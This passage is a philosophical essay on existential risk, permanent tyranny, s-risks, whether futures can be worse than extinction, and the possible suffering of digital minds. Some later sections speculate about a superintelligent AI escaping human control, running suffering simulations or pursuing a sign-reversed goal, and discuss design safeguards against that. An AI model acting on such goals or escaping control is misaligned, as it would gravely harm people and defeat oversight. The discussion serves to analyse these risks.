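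Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people permanently lose their influence over the future only when no realistic way of reversing the loss remains. Handing decisions to machines isn't enough, because people may still be able to replace the machines or change the arrangement. Evidence of serious harm doesn't show that the loss will be permanent either. By that standard, there is a plausible case that AI could make a tyranny last much longer than past ones, but nobody has shown that one could last for ever.

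Lock-in can also happen without a tyrant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that powerful AI systems could preserve the defects in today's values and so end moral progress. If people in 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal in much of the world. We may be making equally serious mistakes without knowing it.

A permanent tyranny might not cause permanent agony. Caplan notes that drugs or genetic engineering could make a population so docile that its rulers no longer needed violence, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Terror creates enemies, so the regimes most likely to last may be those whose subjects suffer least. A regime might still be cruel for its own sake, like the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose spokesman promises "progress towards more pain". But the methods that would make a tyranny permanent don't by themselves make it painful,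 so anyone who fears permanent suffering has to explain why the cruelty would continue once it was no longer useful.

### Whose values decide what counts as a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp object that the concept of existential risk relies on values most people may not share. If an existential catastrophe is a loss of humanity's potential, somebody has to decide what that potential is. Bostrom's 2013 account includes reaching the highest feasible level of technology. A future in which people lived sustainably and as equals for a billion years without major technological progress would then be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

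Ord tried to avoid this problem by leaving "potential" open. He suggested that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks and then take its time deciding what future it wants, in what he called the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp answer that we can't protect our potential before we know what it is. Someone who hopes to overcome the limits of the human body sees slower technological progress as a danger, while someone who fears the technology sees it as a precaution.

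This is a strong objection to counting stagnation as a catastrophe, but a much weaker objection to counting permanent, severe suffering as one. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost nobody would want to live in some futures, and suggest that researchers could start by listing the dystopias that most moral theories reject. Any such list would include a world of endless torture.

They also worry about what people who think a permanent catastrophe outweighs everything else will do to prevent one. Bostrom has discussed surveillance of the whole population as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation, and Cremer and Kemp fear that an authoritarian state would take over such a system. Caplan similarly feared that exaggerated warnings of doom would persuade countries to unite under one government, making permanent totalitarianism possible. 80,000 Hours agrees that this is a serious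 risk but thinks that strong international institutions may be necessary to control dangerous technologies, and says it doesn't know how to balance the two concerns.

Calling a disaster temporary can also make its victims seem unimportant. Bostrom wrote that, for humanity as a whole, even the worst wars and plagues were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He called them tragic for the people they affected, and said that an endurable disaster may still be very serious and that being endurable does not make it acceptable. But Cremer and Kemp complain that his ranking of disasters leaves little money for catastrophes that would kill enormous numbers of people without threatening the long-term future.

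Someone could accept the ranking and still think we owe a great deal to people in danger now, just as a doctor may treat the patient in front of her even though research would save more lives. Calling the suffering of people in such danger "temporary" is also often wrong. The Khmer Rouge held power in Cambodia for about four years and killed roughly a quarter of the population, and the people it starved or tortured to death suffered for the rest of their lives.

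## Futures worse than extinction

Bostrom's term "existential catastrophe" covers both the death of everyone and a permanent dystopia, so it doesn't rank one as worse than the other. People who worry about futures full of suffering use two narrower terms. An *s-risk* is a risk of severe suffering far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. A *hyperexistential risk* is a risk of an outcome worse than the quick death of everyone.

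A possible future counts as an s-risk based only on how much severe suffering it would involve. To be a hyperexistential risk, it must be worse than extinction, which also depends on any happiness it would contain.

| Future | S-risk | Hyperexistential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies quickly | No | No |
| Ten thousand survivors live in agony for a century, then die | No | Yes |
| People fill the universe, a quarter of them in agony and the rest happy | Yes | Only if the happiness doesn't make up for the suffering |
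| People fill the universe, all of them in agony | Yes | Yes |

The mixed future comes from Max Daniel, who gave the Foundational Research Institute talk on s-risks. He pointed out that someone who thinks its happiness outweighs its suffering might even see it as humanity reaching its full potential. For that person, it would be an s-risk but not an existential catastrophe.

Neither definition sets a minimum duration for the suffering. An s-risk could involve an enormous number of people who each suffer for an hour, and civilisation might recover afterwards.

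### From one tortured person to a universe of them

Daniel started with the example of lifelong torture without escape, which extends Bostrom's scale of severity beyond death. His real-life example was battery hens, whose lives many people think are so bad that it would be better not to bring them into existence. He then widened the scope, arguing that extinction removes everything valuable from humanity's future, but an s-risk could affect all sentient life and fill the universe with something much worse than nothing.

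The torture victim would be better off dying now, while the hen would have been better off never having lived. The hen is the closer comparison for most inhabitants of a distant future, because they don't exist yet. An earlier example described a life with thirty years worth −300 in total, followed by a remainder worth 100. If the thirty bad years were equally bad, anyone living such a life would be better off continuing it after the age of twenty. Yet on the additive view, a future made up entirely of such lives would be worse than an empty one. So a future can be worse than extinction even if most of the adults in it have good reason to stay alive.

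Daniel also gave a toy example in which engineers could guarantee that a superintelligent AI would shut down after 1,000 years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, presumably because the AI could kill everyone before then, but it would prevent a long-lasting s-risk. If the suffering would otherwise have continued at the same level for a million years, the shutdown would remove 99.9% of it.

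The example shows why someone worried about suffering might want different safeguards from someone worried about extinction. But a thousand years is longer than any human life, so the shutdown would come too late for most human victims. A mind running on a computer at a thousand times the speed of a brain would experience those years as a million. With enough victims, the suffering before the shutdown could itself be an s-risk.

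### Why a population is different from a patient

If one person can be better off dead, humanity could be better off extinct in a case where every life still to come would be bad enough. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that even theories that count additional people as good should imply that it is better for a population not to exist if all its members are sufficiently wretched.

A terrible future would usually be worse for some people than for others. Suppose that the rest of life is worth −10 to each of nine billion people and 20 to each of another billion. The total is −70 billion, so on the additive view a quick, painless death for everyone would be an improvement. But while a patient who chooses death gives up her own future to escape her own pain, here a billion people would lose good lives so that others could escape. Many of the nine billion might object too, just as some of the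 adults interviewed in England preferred ten years in the worst health state to dying.

If the nine billion could each choose to die, nobody would have to kill the billion who wanted to live. So extinction is much more plausibly an improvement when people can't make that choice. Even if they could, some would stay alive in misery for the sake of their families, and infants and animals couldn't choose.

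Killing everyone would also violate the rights of people who never agreed to die. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Someone can think an empty world would be better than the future we face and still think that killing everyone to bring it about would be monstrous. Torres reports that almost nobody who favours extinction supports killing everyone. Benatar, for example, accepts only an extinction in which people choose not to have children.

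This is a good answer to the objection about consent, but in practice the inhabitants of the worst futures might have no say over whether their rulers created more victims. In that case they couldn't end suffering by agreeing not to have children, so the only form of extinction that Benatar accepts might not be available to them.

### The chance of recovery

Extinction also ends any chance of things getting better. Suppose that a miserable civilisation suffers 1 unit each century, that recovery would bring a future worth 1,000, and that the chance of recovery is the same every century. If the chance is 1%, people can expect 100 bad centuries before recovery, so survival is worth 1,000 − 100 = 900. If it is 0.1%, they can expect 1,000 bad centuries, and survival is worth 0. At any lower chance, extinction would be better on the additive view.

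Handfield therefore thinks ten or twenty grim generations aren't enough to make extinction better, because later generations may flourish. Extinction would be better only if the outlook were grim for all future generations. He expects that to happen eventually, since the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable and the universe will run out of usable energy. Even then, the last generations might want successors to continue the projects that give their own lives meaning, even though those successors would be wretched.

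To justify ending humanity before a terrible future becomes locked in, someone would have to know that misery was coming and would never end. Nobody has shown that even a tyranny could last forever. Someone might compare the choice to that of a person with dementia who decides to die before losing the ability to decide, but she is forecasting only her own life, and even that forecast can be badly wrong.

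Suffering-focused writers can question the 1,000 instead. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, compares a future without people to a lifeless planet, and finds it unreasonable to call the planet's condition a disaster. If nobody misses out when happy people are never born, a good future can offset the bad centuries only through its benefits to people who already exist. He adds that the people who enjoyed the good future would usually not be those who had suffered.

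The opposing view gives that good future enormous value. Torres quotes Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who wrote that the worst thing about extinction would be that "there would be no future generations". Some writers estimate that the universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ people living in computer simulations. If most of them were happy, their happiness might far outweigh even a very long period of misery. The dispute about recovery is therefore mostly about whether creating happy people is good, and only partly about how likely recovery is.

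### Whether happiness could outweigh the suffering

In Daniel's mixed future, three people are happy for every one in agony. If the happiness is as intense as the suffering and counts equally, the good is three times as large as the bad. If suffering counts three times as much, the good and the bad balance, and if it counts more than that, extinction would be better. If the agony crosses a lexical threshold, no amount of happiness can outweigh it.

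In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) describes humanity's survival as a gamble that could go well or very badly. He quotes Parfit's belief that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and notes that this is much weaker than saying they will. He asks what different theories imply about whether survival is good.

Negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, seems to be the view that most clearly favours human extinction. Mogensen replies that it favours the extinction of everything that can suffer, not just humans. An engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably leave most other animals alive. Their suffering would continue, with no one left to try to reduce it.

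Many people accept a weaker view, the procreation asymmetry, which says that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. This may seem to favour extinction too. Some future people will be miserable, and the happy ones can't make up for them. Mogensen thinks this reasoning fails, and gives an example with up to three people:

| Population | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
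|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad life and one good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The asymmetry implies that a world with only Afryea is no better than one with Afryea and two modest lives. But adding one bad life and one good life seems better than adding the two modest ones, because Csaba gains 4 and Beom-seok loses only 2. If the world with only Afryea were better than this mixture, it would also be better than the world with the two modest lives, which the asymmetry rules out. So a population with a miserable member isn't always worse than a smaller one without any.

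The asymmetry therefore doesn't make extinction better just because some future people will be miserable. But it doesn't much support survival either. By similar reasoning, adding happy people can cancel out other benefits of survival, so survival is not better overall. The example also depends on Beom-seok's life being only slightly bad. If he were tortured all his life, many people would deny that Csaba's gain made up for his loss. And if nearly every future life were miserable, there would be too few happy ones for this reply to help.

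Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, favours survival only if the total is positive once animals are included. Mogensen also considers a version that gives the highest human goods lexical priority, so that a few excellent human lives could outweigh any number of slightly bad lives. He suggests that this might cover chickens raised for meat, if their lives are close enough to the zero level. But a life of constant torture is far below that level, so this version doesn't by itself show that good lives could outweigh an s-risk.

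### Who bears the risk and who benefits

Even if a good future would outweigh a bad one, it may be wrong to gamble with other people's lives for the good one. Knutsson thinks you may drive a little less carefully than usual to get someone to hospital and save them from lifelong pain, although this puts pedestrians at slightly more risk. But he thinks you may not put pedestrians at risk just to make someone else's pleasure more intense. He calls such a gain a "pure benefit", because it doesn't reduce anything bad.

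His argument about the future has four premises:

1. It is especially hard to justify exposing people to a risk of extreme suffering if they haven't consented and only others would benefit.
2. It is harder still if the benefit is pure.
3. Filling space with happy people would be a pure benefit, and trying to do it would risk extreme suffering.
4. The people who suffered if it went badly would not be the people who were happy if it went well.

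The fourth premise needs some explanation. A woman who gambles on immortality might end up happy or miserable, so she bears the risk for her own possible benefit. But two very different futures would contain different people, so the victims of the bad one would never have had a chance of the good one.

Knutsson concludes that we should generally try to prevent extinction or create a happy future only in ways that don't increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. He doubts that positive value exists, but his argument doesn't depend on this. Someone can accept that happiness is good and still deny that we may risk torturing one person to provide it for another.

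This argument is strong against settling space as fast as possible in the hope of creating trillions of happy people, but weaker against preventing a pandemic, because saving billions of people from an early death prevents harm and so is not a pure benefit. Knutsson agrees that those deaths matter, and would treat them like deaths in any other disaster. But he thinks there is something selfish about a group that prolongs its existence by putting future people at risk.

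A critic could reply that every generation does this by having children. Some of the children born this year will suffer unbearably, and the rest of us will benefit from having a next generation to look after us. If the principle makes ordinary reproduction wrong, many people will reject it. Knutsson might accept part of this conclusion, since he describes not creating people as an exceptionally effective way to protect them. Even so, his argument doesn't support killing anyone. He objects to risking harm to people without their consent, and killing eight billion people who haven't consented would seem inconsistent with that.

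### What people say in surveys

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans how much happiness makes a world worth having. Some imagined a world of 1,000 people, each either as happy as someone falling in love or as unhappy as someone being tortured. On average, they said that 76% of the people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world. The others imagined that everybody was extremely happy some of the time and extremely unhappy the rest. On average, they said that people would have to be happy 75% of the time. The two groups therefore set nearly the same standard for trade-offs between people and trade-offs within a life, although many philosophers think that trade-offs between people are harder to justify.

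Going by the average answer, Daniel's mixed future, in which three quarters of people are happy, would be about as good as no future. But participants may have thought that the suffering of torture is more intense than the pleasure of falling in love. Caviola and colleagues therefore gave another 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. The table compares their average answers with the share of people who would have to be happy to offset the suffering if every point on the scale counted equally.

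| People in the imagined world | Average answer | If every point counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy (+100) or extremely unhappy (−100) | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy (+1) or extremely unhappy (−100) | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy (+100) or mildly unhappy (−1) | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy (+1) or mildly unhappy (−1) | 65% | 50% |

The survey is good evidence that people want a clear majority to be happy, but poor evidence of how they weigh happiness against suffering. In the first row, participants seem to give suffering more than twice the weight of happiness. In the second row, counting every point equally would require 99% of people to be happy, and giving suffering extra weight would require more, yet participants asked for less than 99%. Their answers changed with intensity, but by far too little for them to have been adding up points.

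The Unjournal's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* suggests that the wording of the questions could explain the asymmetry. It also questions whether the answers reflect real moral intuitions, because the survey may have forced people into a utilitarian way of thinking they don't share. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* uses the same research to argue that preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings should be a priority. The results suggest that most people would consider a mostly miserable future worse than nothing. But the average participant would also accept a world in which one person in ten was tortured, as long as the other nine were extremely happy. That could be an s-risk if the world were large enough.

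In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order from best to worst. Of those who did, only 23% thought the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between nobody dying and 80% dying. In a separate group, who read that the survivors' descendants would live in a utopia, 77% thought so. In an American sample, the share rose from 19% to 67%.

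People think extinction is worse if it means losing a better future. We might also expect a terrible future to make extinction seem less bad, or even welcome. But none of the five versions of this experiment described a terrible future, so the results don't show how much one would change people's judgment.

The same caution applies to *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, between 6.5% and 9.1% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Most participants assumed that extinction would involve a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, though on average they thought even painless extinction would be bad. They were presumably comparing extinction with the future they expected,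 and few people expect universal torture.

### Minds that could not die

Human beings die even if their captors want to keep them alive, but a digital mind (a conscious mind that runs on a computer) might be unable to escape through death. It could be an upload of a human brain, like Greta in the *Black Mirror* story, or software that never had a body.

The owner of the computer would decide whether the mind kept running, and might give it no way to shut itself down. If the mind deleted itself anyway, the owner could restart it from a saved copy. Some people would say that the restarted mind was the same person, who had gained only a pause. Others would say that the first person had escaped and the owner had created a new victim. On either view, the mind could not stop the suffering by deleting itself. The owner could also run thousands of copies at once, and deleting one would not help the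 others.

Copying and restarting also make it harder to say how long anyone has suffered. Suppose an owner puts a mind through an hour of pain, erases its memory of that hour, and repeats this a million times. That is 114 years of pain, but each hour feels like the first. The mind never becomes exhausted, gets used to the pain, or reaches a maximal endurable time. On the additive view, the total is the same whether this is one person suffering for 114 years or a million people suffering for an hour each, but the difference matters a great deal if later time counts more because it follows earlier time.

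Some digital minds might have very short lives. Mogensen mentions the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that an economy of uploaded minds would rely heavily on "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to do a single task. A spur in pain could expect the pain to end soon, but it couldn't end it any sooner, because its owner would decide when to delete it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a scenario in which trillions of artificial minds work in terrible conditions. This would be an s-risk even if they were all spurs and none of them suffered for longer than a day.

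All of this assumes that a computer program can have experiences and that some of them could be bad. Daniel said that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow this in principle, though he acknowledged that not everyone agrees. Even if those views are right, they don't imply that any particular program feels anything. A program that begs its owner to delete it might be in agony, or it might produce those words without feeling anything.

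In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the experts' median forecast gave a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030. Their median estimate was that within ten years of the first one, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a trillion humans. The experts disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good overall in that decade. These forecasts are informed opinion, not evidence that machines can feel.

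If machines can't be conscious, the worst cases become much less likely. A tyrant would have to torture living bodies, which are much harder than software to copy, restart or maintain for a million years. But the 10⁵⁸ happy people in computer simulations could no longer be counted among the losses from extinction. Someone who dismisses digital suffering as science fiction therefore can't use digital happiness to argue that extinction would be the greatest possible loss.

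### How such a future might come about

Daniel thought that few people would want to create suffering on this scale, and that deliberate cruelty accounts for only a small part of the risk. People might create huge numbers of digital minds that can't communicate, and never notice that the minds are suffering. An AI with some unrelated goal might run conscious simulations to learn about the world, or build conscious programs that learn from pain as people learn not to touch a hot plate. Suffering could also come from conflict. The man who tormented Greta wanted her to obey, and got no satisfaction from her pain.

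The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that developers should stay far away from any AI design that could produce a future worse than extinction. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* explains that an AI with a complete description of human values could also work out what people would hate most. If an error reversed the sign of its goal, it would pursue the worst outcome instead of the best, and anyone who wanted to blackmail it would know what to threaten. The entry therefore suggests that early AI systems shouldn't learn all of human values, and that people who label examples for them should give death and worse fates the same label. An AI with a reversed goal might then kill everyone, but it wouldn't pursue anything worse. One reader objected that it is hard to learn what people value without also learning what they want to avoid. Another pointed out that an AI trained this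 way wouldn't care whether it caused extinction or something worse, and wouldn't let a patient in agony die. The last objection is serious for an AI that makes medical decisions, but much less so for one with a narrow task that leaves those decisions to people.

### Probability and Pascal's wager

Daniel claimed that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. He argued that they require only conscious machines and superintelligent AI, and that people already have other reasons to expect both.

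This shows that s-risks are possible without much extra speculation, but it doesn't show that they are nearly as likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI escapes human control, a 50% chance that it then creates conscious programs, and a 20% chance that enough of them suffer severely. The chance of all three is 1%, a tenth of the chance of losing control. People could also create suffering minds while remaining in control, which would add to the total. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones. Daniel put the burden of proof on anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks, but that doesn't establish how likely s-risks are.

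He also warned that we underestimate unprecedented events because we can't recall an example. That is fair, but fiction may have the opposite effect by making a scenario easy to imagine. Torres similarly criticizes detailed predictions about superintelligence because each added detail can make a story more believable while making it less likely to be true.

The more general worry is that concern about s-risks repeats Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that hell is so bad that we should try to avoid it however unlikely it is. Daniel replied that Pascal relied on one arbitrarily chosen religious tradition, whereas forecasts of s-risks draw on scientific theories and knowledge of the world. He also rejected the argument that we should work on s-risks simply because they are the worst risks, since it also matters how likely they are, whether we can do anything about them, and how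 many people are already trying.

This reply works if the probability is reasonably high. People insure their homes against fires even when the chance of one in a given year is below 1%, and this isn't usually seen as a form of Pascal's wager. But if the chance were one in 10²⁰, and the risk seemed important only because of the number of possible victims, it would make little difference that the estimate came from science rather than a religious text. The same is true of arguments that multiply a tiny reduction in extinction risk by 10⁵⁸ future lives.

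Arbital recommends avoiding even tiny probabilities of a hyperexistential catastrophe. That is sensible if the precaution requires little sacrifice, as might be true of giving two kinds of bad outcome the same label. It would be much harder to justify giving up a cure for a common disease to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture on a cosmic scale.

A shelter that helps people survive a disaster makes every later future more likely, including the terrible ones, so its value depends on how good we expect the future to be. Some other precautions don't depend on these estimates. Preventing a war between great powers, for example, could reduce the risks of both extinction and lasting misery, and it would save people who are alive now.
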